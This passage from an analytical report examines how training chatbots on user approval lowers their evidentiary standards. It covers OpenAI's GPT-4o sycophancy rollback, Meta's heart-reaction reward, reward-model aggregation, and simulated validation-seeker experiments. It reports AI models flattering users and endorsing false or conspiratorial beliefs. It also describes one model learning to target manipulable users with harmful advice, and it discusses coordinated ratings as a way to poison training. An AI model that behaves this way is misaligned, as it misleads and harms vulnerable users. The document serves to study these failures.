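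The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it measured users' approval, which the new training reward also encouraged. If people tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well on both the test and the reward, so the good test result was hardly independent evidence that the training had worked.

The rollout in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

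The restored version had the problem too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and that these included the March version the company went back to. The reward added in April therefore can't account for all of the flattery.

Users had approved of the new version in the test, but others objected loudly within hours of its release. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. A joke like this tests whether the model will praise a bad idea, which a single pleasant answer doesn't reveal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes Reddit users who tested ChatGPT more systematically. They gave it business plans they knew to be bad, pretended to be somebody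 else, or put the same question to a rival model.

Other people on Reddit wanted the affirmation, and those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought it out for support. Noshin and colleagues found their material by searching for words related to sycophancy, so it can't show how common either attitude is. But the two groups would rate the same reply differently, and a user who wants to hear that she is right, whether or not she is, may be sincere when she gives it a thumbs-up.

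The episode is only indirect evidence about the standard of proof. OpenAI's account concerns flattery and emotional validation, and gives no figures for how often the model endorsed false claims before and after the update. Still, the model's statement that a hopeless business had potential was a factual claim with very little support.

### What Meta gained by training on hearts

Meta has published the kind of figures that OpenAI's account lacks. Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama model to earn "Love Reactions", the hearts that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot by pressing and holding it. They chose hearts because they are unambiguously positive and common enough to train on, and because people who give them are more likely to keep using the chatbot.

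That link with retention was modest. Users whose rate of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For example, that is the difference between a 50 per cent chance of staying and a chance of about 52 per cent. A similar increase in the rate of thumbs-up ratings went with 5 per cent higher odds, and one in thumbs-down ratings with 7 per cent lower odds. The analysis accounted for how many messages people sent on the first day, but it doesn't show that the answers that got hearts caused anyone to stay.

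The researchers then trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, so a careful answer that got no heart had the same label as a wrong one. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time. Its average scores also closely tracked the rise and fall in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

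In the main experiment, the researchers combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied only the weight on hearts. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
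| Unsafe answers to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the smaller weight and by 28 per cent with the larger one, mostly in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Meta reports drops in helpfulness of 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages are a poor measure here because the scores have no fixed zero point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.25 points lower, as those from the version with the larger weight did on average, should still win about 44 comparisons in 100.

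People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving, and in one exchange it did so repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The most important result for the standard of proof, reported in the appendix, is that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users had given some of the hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. The researchers concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

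A reward that ignores the truth can still change how much evidence a model needs. In the previous section's example, a right assertion earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3, a hedge earned 0, and the threshold was 0.75. Now add a bonus of $b$ points for any assertion, right or wrong, because users like the way it sounds. Asserting pays when $p - 3(1-p) + b$ is above 0, which gives

$$p > \frac{3-b}{4}$$

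A bonus of 1 point brings the threshold down from 0.75 to 0.5.

Han and colleagues did not measure whether users give more hearts to flat claims than to hedged ones, so the size of any such difference is unknown. They found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. An assistant that declines to endorse a claim might get the same reaction.

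### Accuracy and approval

None of this shows how people would rate an accurate assistant compared with a compliant one if everybody had to give a rating. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to testing that. They set up four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The baseline had no special instructions. One sycophantic persona was told to validate the user mildly, and the other to do so even at the expense of the facts.

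The researchers first tested the personas on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After the model answered, a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a different view. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas and rated the conversations on five-point scales.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, relative to objective | Satisfaction, relative to objective |
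|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Most sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four personas knew about the same amount, scoring between 53 and 54.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test without any pressure. They differed in what they accepted as a reason to change an answer. The objective persona was told that repeating a claim more forcefully is not new evidence, while the most sycophantic persona was told to assume that a user who pushed back knew better. In effect, the most sycophantic persona treated the user's insistence as evidence and nearly always gave in.

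People rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. Everyone in the study rated their conversations, so the gap can't be explained by only a few keen people choosing to rate. A developer who compared the personas by user satisfaction would have rejected the objective one, which was the most accurate. People were still fairly satisfied with it, giving it an average of 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the baseline.

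Neither sycophantic persona earned significantly higher ratings than the baseline, so users' approval may level off well before a model agrees with everything they say. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views on 72 to 80 per cent of the items in three benchmarks, so more agreement may have had little room to raise ratings. But with about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small preference for more flattery, which training could then amplify.

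The participants discussed content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They were not rating factual answers, so an assistant that disagreed with them was not necessarily correcting a mistake. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. The quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between personas. Naveed and Fain therefore do not claim that people knowingly prefer wrong answers.

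It was also unclear whether people disliked the objective persona's disagreement or its manner. Its instructions told it to skip unnecessary praise, keep things brief and admit when it was unsure. If people missed the praise, a developer could close the ratings gap by making the tone warmer, without changing the accuracy. If they disliked being contradicted or hearing that the assistant was unsure, a warmer tone would help less, and training on their ratings would discourage the habits that kept its answers accurate.

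## How many users' ratings become one threshold

Some users want an assistant to tell them they are right, and others want to hear when they are wrong. Developers train one model on ratings from both groups. The model's resulting standard of proof depends partly on the form of the ratings and partly on whether the model can distinguish the two kinds of user.

### Averaging over people the model cannot see

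A reward model receives the prompt and the answers but nothing about the person who judged them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions she had or how careless she was that day. If two raters make opposite choices about the same pair of answers for reasons like these, the reward model can't learn that each choice suits a different sort of person, so it has to fit one set of scores to both.

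Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this with Anthropic's preference data, in which raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of the prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so for 4 per cent. A reward model trained on both sets, without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed, did so for 25 per cent, which reflects an intermediate standard that no rater had been asked to apply.

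The same thing can happen with validation-seeking users. Suppose a model learns from numerical rewards. When it endorses a doubtful claim instead of challenging it, it gains 3 points from each validation-seeking user and loses 1 point with everyone else. If a fraction $s$ of users seek validation, the average gain from endorsing is

$$3s - (1-s) = 4s - 1$$

This is positive once $s$ exceeds 0.25. With 30 per cent validation-seekers, a model that can't tell users apart gets the highest average rating by endorsing the claim to everyone, including the 70 per cent who would rather it didn't. More generally, if endorsing gains $G$ points from each seeker and loses $L$ from each other user, it raises the average rating when $s$ is above $L/(G+L)$. This has the same form as the threshold for asserting a claim, with users' tastes in place of the losses from the two mistakes.

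### What comparisons leave out

The 25 per cent figure depends on rewards that reflect how much people care, whereas a comparison records only which answer someone preferred. In the same population, the endorsing answer would win 30 comparisons out of 100, so a reward model would learn to score it lower than the other answer. It would score higher only if validation-seekers outnumbered everyone else. Thumbs data falls in between, because a click doesn't show how strongly someone feels, but people with strong feelings may be more likely to click.

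Ignoring how much people care can also do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and are slightly annoyed by information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons would lead the chatbot to leave this information out, although the poorer students lose far more than the others gain. But they also point out that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the validation-seekers example, giving every user equal weight protects the majority from a minority that cares more.

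They also prove that no method can always recover people's average preferences from comparisons alone. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes one that can if people's preferences vary symmetrically around the average. The imaginary validation-seekers don't meet that condition, because a few people gain a lot and many lose a little.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two possible answers, training on comparisons doesn't simply follow the majority but ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, the average win rate it predicts for each answer must equal the actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the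 fit. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted average win rates, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

Suppose the question is whether magnesium helps with sleep. Fifty-five per cent of raters rank a flat yes first, a hedge second and a flat no third. The other 45 per cent rank the hedge first, the flat no second and the flat yes third.

| Answer | Against the flat yes | Against the hedge | Against the flat no | Average |
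|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat yes | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Hedge | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Flat no | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The hedge gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the flat yes. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that the hedge would beat the flat yes in about 63 comparisons out of 100, but it wins 45. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count rewards broadly acceptable answers and penalises divisive ones. Critics complain that it favours bland options. For a disputed claim, the bland option may well be the hedge, so averaging can sometimes raise the standard of proof.

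That result depends on which answers the raters see. In this example, the hedge comes first only if flat noes make up more than a tenth of the answers in the comparisons. If the base model rarely writes a flat no, the hedge has fewer easy comparisons to win, and the flat yes scores highest. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with near-copies. A model may write the same answer in many slightly different wordings, and adding more of them can change other answers' scores even though nobody's opinion has changed.

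Developers can also change which answer wins by combining ratings differently. Many take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. The flat yes wins both of its votes, so it would now come first.

Raters can also change the result by misreporting what they like. If the 55 per cent pretended to prefer the flat no to the hedge, the hedge's average would fall to 45 per cent, the flat no's would rise to 50, and the flat yes would win with 55. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives people an incentive to do this.

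All this assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons for any one question and has to generalise from comparisons on other questions, so its ranking may differ from the Borda count.

### When training raises agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on such scores makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. For a prompt that contains such a belief, they divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Gentle training makes agreement more common when the agreeing answers earn more reward on average than the correcting ones, and less common when they earn less. Under stronger training, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter more than the group's average.

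In the simplest case, all answers in a group get the same reward, as in the earlier example of the flat yes and the hedge. If agreeing answers score $g$ points higher than correcting ones and the tilt strength (the inverse of Lambert's β) is $t$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{tg}$. With a gap of 0.5 and a tilt strength of 1, the multiplier is about 1.65.

| Agreement before training | After training, tilt strength 1 | After training, tilt strength 4 |
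|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 45% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% |
| 90% | 94% | 98.5% |

A model's answers therefore change little where its knowledge is firm and most where it is unsure. It will still almost never accept that the Earth is flat, but if it wavered over magnesium, it will waver much less. Even firm knowledge is not fully protected, because at a tilt strength of 4 the model agrees about seven times as often with the belief it had nearly always corrected.

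Raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers determine the reward gap between them. Shapira and colleagues show that agreeing answers can win most of these comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 80 per cent of agreeing answers are polite and beat a correction 70 times in 100, while the other 20 per cent are grovelling and win only twice in 100. Agreement then wins about 56 per cent of the comparisons. But the polite answers score 0.85 above the corrections and the grovelling ones 3.89 below, so agreeing answers score slightly lower on average. Very gentle training would reduce agreement a little. Stronger training would increase it, because the grovelling answers would soon become rare while the polite ones kept becoming more common.

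The bias is toward agreeing with whatever the user believes, so ratings from people on both sides of an argument don't cancel it out. A model could learn to tell believers in magnesium that it works and doubters that it doesn't, with too little evidence for either claim.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. Raters may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, or they may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the second reason matters most when people rate answers to their own questions, and that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models. Users who click thumbs up or down are rating answers to their own questions, while most paid raters judge answers to other people's. The conjecture is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

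Their experiments measured how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. In each prompt, the user either added a wrong guess to a factual question or objected to the model's first answer. One user, for example, asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and three public reward models scored them. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

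They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Across all the prompts combined, the model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before.

These results support the theory, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The model was told to be supportive when writing the agreeing answers and to put accuracy first when writing the corrections, so the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging style as well as the agreement. The experiment did not control for length or enthusiasm. The paper also derives a penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement, but does not test it on a trained model.

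### An experiment with validation-seekers

A model that learns to please a mixed population by endorsing more claims could end up with a lower criterion, worse discrimination or both. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) investigate which of these happens.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in RLVER, an existing environment for empathetic chatbots. A second language model plays users who talk about their troubles, and it scores how each user feels. The final score is the reward. In RLVER's usual set of 500 user profiles, 24.6 per cent describe someone who privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. The chatbot never sees this goal. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the share of these validation-seekers set at 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 per cent and compared the results.

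The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault and half not. A reply counted as an endorsement if it cleared the poster without naming any fault of theirs. Two language models classified the replies, and their labels largely matched those that two people gave to a sample of 150.

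The original model endorsed about 34 per cent of the at-fault posters, and after training without validation-seekers it endorsed 34 to 36 per cent. Every version trained with validation-seekers endorsed more. For each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers, the rate rose by 3 points according to one judge and by 4 according to the other. Individual runs varied a good deal. For example, when posters asked for honesty, one run with 50 per cent validation-seekers raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 11 points and another raised it by 21.

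Endorsement of posters who were not at fault also rose. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 per cent lowered the criterion by 0.46 on one judge's verdicts and by 0.69 on the other's. Discrimination (d′) did not fall and may have risen slightly. The trained models still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but they sided with posters on weaker evidence.

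The reward-gap formula predicts much the same pattern if endorsement earns the same bonus whether or not the poster is at fault. Across the runs with at least 24.6 per cent validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by about 13 points to 47 per cent, which multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.7. The original model endorsed the other posters 61 per cent of the time, and multiplying those odds by 1.7 gives about 73 per cent. The runs with RLVER's usual mix reached 67 to 78 per cent. This check is rough because it treats all the posts in each group as equally doubtful.

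Asking for honesty did little to stop the model from endorsing posters who were at fault. In one version of the test, posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong. Training still raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 11 points, compared with 13 when they made no request, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even in the original model, the request lowered endorsement by at most 4 points. Users who want a high standard of proof therefore can't count on getting one by asking, at least from a model like this.

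Zhang and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. Models trained with more validation-seekers drifted further from the original model, but drift alone did not account for the change. The emotional score alone did not account for it either. When they replaced it with a general rating of the conversation, from a judge that was given neither the user's goal nor the score, validation-seekers still raised endorsement, though somewhat less. That judge could read the user's reactions, so its ratings probably reflected the same preference indirectly.

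Endorsement rose even when 12 per cent of users were validation-seekers, well below the 25 per cent cutoff in the invented example. The cutoff depends on how much the other users dislike being endorsed, and here they may have disliked it very little. The model also seldom challenged anyone during training, so training had few chances to reward a challenge. Among simulated users who wanted to reflect on their behaviour, endorsement rose from 71 to 92 per cent.

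Some chatbots released by other developers show a similar pattern. Of six empathetic models that Zhang and colleagues could compare with their originals, five were more likely than the originals to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. These models differ from their originals in several ways, so the mix of users may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

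### When the model can tell users apart

A model that can identify validation-seekers can please them without lowering its standard for everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated people with problems such as smoking, gambling or violent anger. Some of them, whom the researchers call gameable, rewarded the model for supporting the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded it for proper advice. Each message came with a stored profile of the user's character.

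Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still advising the rest properly. One test used two nearly identical profiles of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model suggested ways of managing stress when the profile described him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, but told him to shout more often when the profile described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

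Two per cent of users can have such an effect here, though they would hardly matter if the model could not tell users apart. In the invented example, endorsing raises the expected rating whenever there is more than a 25 per cent chance that this particular user wants validation. Without information about individuals, that chance is the same for everyone and equals the share of validation-seekers in the population, so nobody would get the endorsement if the share were 2 per cent and everybody would if it were 30 per cent.

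A clue changes the probability that a particular user is a validation-seeker. If 2 per cent of users are validation-seekers, the odds that a given user is one are 1 to 49, and endorsing raises the expected rating only if those odds are better than 1 to 3. A clue is enough if it is more than about 16 times as common among validation-seekers as among other users. A profile that describes someone as gullible could easily be that informative. The model can then treat a tiny minority differently and answer everyone else as if the minority didn't exist.

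A model targets gameable users less accurately when it has weaker clues about who they are. In further experiments, Williams and colleagues made half of the users gameable and varied what the model could see. An arbitrary sign, such as whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue, was enough for targeting. When users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, the model could still learn something from their replies, and it gave harmful answers in about 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. Williams and colleagues expect such figures to depend on how common gameable users are, because a model that can't be sure which kind of user it is talking to does best by considering how common each kind is.

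Zhang and colleagues test visibility more directly by varying how clearly the user's goal is shown within the same environment. In their main experiment, a user's opening message was a poor guide to the user's goal. A classifier guessing the goal from that message scored 63 per cent, where chance would give 50. When Zhang and colleagues stated the goal in words during training, the model mostly targeted its endorsements at users who wanted them. It endorsed posters who said they wanted validation at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did.

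But stating the goal didn't make endorsements follow the facts of the case more closely. With hidden goals, the model was too lenient with everyone, and with stated goals, it cleared validation-seekers almost automatically. A meaningless tag that identified the type of user did not lead to targeting in the one run that tried it, though favourite colours did in the other study, so it is unclear how obvious a clue has to be to cause targeting.

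Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only what works on the average rater, and any shift in its standard will affect everyone. Ordinary users are easier to tell apart because they describe their lives, return to the same subjects and may use an assistant that stores memories about them. OpenAI found that such memories had sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore lower the standard of proof slightly for everyone and much more for people who make it clear that they want agreement.

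Averaging over many users would hide much of this. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model's scores on two standard tests of sycophancy hardly changed, presumably because the tests contained none of the clues that triggered its harmful answers.

### From moral fault to factual claims

All the users in these two experiments were simulated, and both studies used models far smaller than the leading assistants. Real users who seek validation may reward endorsement less consistently, and real users with other goals may object to it more. Zhang and colleagues note that the effect they found depends on simulated users who clearly prefer to hear that they are right. They also measured moral fault as judged by a crowd on Reddit, and moral fault is more open to opinion than whether a drug works.

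Some evidence suggests that the shift does not carry over to facts. On a test of whether a model gives up correct factual answers to suit the user, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original, although they endorsed at-fault posters 6 to 25 points more often. Perhaps the original model already gave most of the correct answers with high probability, in which case the reward-gap formula predicts little movement. Or perhaps training on emotional conversations doesn't affect factual answers. If the first explanation is right, training could still lower the standard for unsettled factual claims, like the one about magnesium, and a test of questions with well-known answers would not detect the change.

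Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a large shift on factual questions, but for a different reason. They gave a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, multiple-choice arithmetic problems with a hint that someone had suggested a particular option, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They trained several versions, varying how often the hints were right from 10 to 90 per cent of the time. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

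The explanation resembles Shapira and colleagues' result. Training makes a habit more common if it tends to occur in answers that get more reward, even if the habit itself isn't rewarded. Soubki and colleagues show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection alters the average of a trait. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing, so a model that is weak at arithmetic often gets its reward by following the hint.

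Nobody in this experiment wanted validation, and the rewards were accurate, yet the model learned to give too much weight to other people's suggestions. This changed what it treats as evidence. A larger model that could do the arithmetic would have less reason to rely on the suggestions. But on questions a model can't work out for itself, training with users who are usually right could teach it to accept users' answers even when they are wrong.

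## Whether feedback from believers in fringe claims shifts the model

Some people who rate an assistant's answers hold fringe beliefs, meaning factual claims that only a small minority accepts and that nearly everyone who has studied the evidence rejects. These beliefs could reach the model if sincere believers reward answers that agree with them, if an organised group rates answers to push a claim, or if a developer openly asks the public for contested claims to train on.

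A fringe claim can be true, but a believer's thumbs-up is not evidence that it is. If believers approve of nine in ten answers that agree with them, whether or not the claim is true, their approval gives no reason to change the claim's probability.

### Conversations that confirm a false belief

The main evidence on sincere believers comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest.

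One scale measured "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. It had four levels, from none to severe. Claude might let a mistaken statistic pass in a mild case and support a questionable belief in a moderate one. In a severe case, it might confirm a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or supply made-up information. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

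The model graded 0.076 per cent of conversations as severe, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe ones. About one in 2,100 conversations (0.048 per cent) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. The researchers think the true figure is probably higher, because people may act on a belief without telling Claude.

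Among 7,200 conversations graded moderate or severe, the most common problem was that Claude sycophantically validated something the user already believed. It seldom invented the falsehoods itself. The second most common problem was false precision, where Claude gave specific answers about things nobody could know. In one group of severe conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user. In another, it endorsed HIV denial and false claims about vaccines and electromagnetic fields, dropping its caution after users pushed back.

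Most of these conversations escalated as users took each confirmation from Claude as proof and built a larger claim on it.

### How users rated them

The researchers also examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

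Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The researchers point out that the signs of such actions often include regret, whereas people can adopt a false belief without noticing anything wrong. A thumbs-down can therefore correct a mistake only if the user recognises it.

The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't simply reflect topics that attract generous ratings. Timing might explain part of it. Approval of all rated conversations rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, and conversations with the potential to distort beliefs also became more common, especially after May 2025. The study compares these conversations with a single average for the whole period, which a typical conversation from October 2025 would exceed by about 4 points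 regardless of its content.

The ratings are good evidence that users did not generally punish validation, but weaker evidence that validation was what they liked. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have been rewarding Claude's warmth or its help with something else. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. People who dislike constant agreement may also have left before their conversations went far enough to count as moderate or severe.

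These conversations may also be more common among those that users rate. In August 2025 about 1 per cent of rated conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, roughly 20 times the rate in the December sample of all conversations. The researchers warn against comparing the two samples directly, because users choose what to rate. Still, a developer that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't assume that a problem is as rare in its training data as in ordinary use.

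### Whether the approval reaches the model

Users' approval of answers that validate them matters for training only if it affects the reward. *Who's in Charge?* tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers chose 360 artificial conversations likely to get a bad reply. In some, the user put forward a conspiracy theory or denied established science. In others, the user asked Claude to judge their worth or make a decision for them.

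Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and another model marked the ones that supported the distortion. The researchers then picked the reply that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, the marked replies should have been picked more often if the reward model favoured validation, or less often if it penalised it. The rate hardly changed.

This reward model did not prefer validation as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage it either. The result combines false beliefs with moral judgements and personal decisions, so it doesn't show how the reward model treated false beliefs alone. All four published examples in which the reward model preferred the worse reply concern everyday advice, such as how to handle a toddler's tantrum. The model that marked the replies was also inconsistent, which could have hidden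 a small effect.

A reward model trained only on users' clicks might behave differently. Meta's, which was trained on heart reactions, was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. The evidence that users' beliefs affect their approval is therefore stronger than the evidence that their approval changes the model.

### What the longest exchanges contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines extreme cases, using the chat logs of 19 people whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The researchers recruited many of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and where the model was known, most came from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to search the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour.

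Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. The language model labelled 15.5 per cent of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages as showing some form of sycophancy. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great historical, cosmic or spiritual importance.

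These percentages may be too high. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, the language model marked the target behaviour as present 49 times, while most of the human readers did so only 25 times. The participants also came forward because of harm, so the percentages don't measure how chatbots treat fringe beliefs in general.

The chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against a belief. When one user discussing AI sentience brought articles and other people's accounts suggesting that AI was not sentient, the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. In another exchange, a chatbot assured a user that a failed first test didn't make the idea wrong, because the work was still in its first phase.

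A high threshold offers little protection if the chatbot counts only the evidence that seems to support a claim. Suppose a claim starts with a 1 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. The chatbot doubles the odds whenever something seems to fit the claim and ignores everything that doesn't. After ten doublings, the odds are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent, so the claim passes a 90 per cent threshold even though the chatbot never lowered it.

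Some of these beliefs began with the chatbot. One user came to think they had invented a way to see into the future after a chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights and got an invented framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user and chatbot then developed together. Chatbots rarely invented claims in Anthropic's much larger sample, but these cases show that users can end up rewarding fringe beliefs they didn't hold when the conversation began.

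Moore and colleagues measured how long conversations continued, though they had no user ratings. Messages that gave the user or the chat grand significance tended to come before longer stretches of conversation. This link may not be causal, because a user who is already absorbed may both prompt such messages and keep talking. OpenAI considered patterns of use as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when testing new versions of ChatGPT. If a developer treats longer conversations as a sign of quality, believers could influence which version it launches without rating anything.

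### Organised rating

A group that wants an assistant to repeat a claim might coordinate its ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* found in a laboratory study that ratings from a single account could make a small model favour a false claim. No deployed assistant is publicly known to have shifted this way.

The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance. Developers rarely say how much weight they give to users' ratings, and outsiders can't inspect the ratings. If a model began to endorse a claim after an update, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the cause was coordinated ratings, new training documents, changed instructions or the tastes of ordinary users. But a laboratory result doesn't show that the same thing would work on a commercial assistant, whose developer may screen ratings from a very large number of people and then combine them with other rewards. The evidence so far establishes a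 risk but doesn't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

Even a developer with full access to the ratings could find it hard to tell a coordinated campaign from sincere agreement. Members of an online community for a disputed illness may all use the same assistant, ask it similar questions and approve of similar answers without anyone organising them. Their ratings would have the same effect on training whatever their motives.

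### xAI's call for "divisive facts"

In June 2025 Elon Musk asked the public for contested claims to train Grok on. The request followed a dispute over Grok's answer to a user's question about political violence in the United States. Grok had replied that more of it had come from the right than from the left since 2016. Musk called this objectively false and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", but Grok had cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security, according to Gold's *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*.

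A few days later Musk asked users of X for "divisive facts", which he called "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that he asked people to post examples under his message. Musk planned to have a new version of Grok rewrite all of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain on the result.

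Many of the replies were false. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists claims that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (Axios, 2025) adds that some people submitted Holocaust denial.

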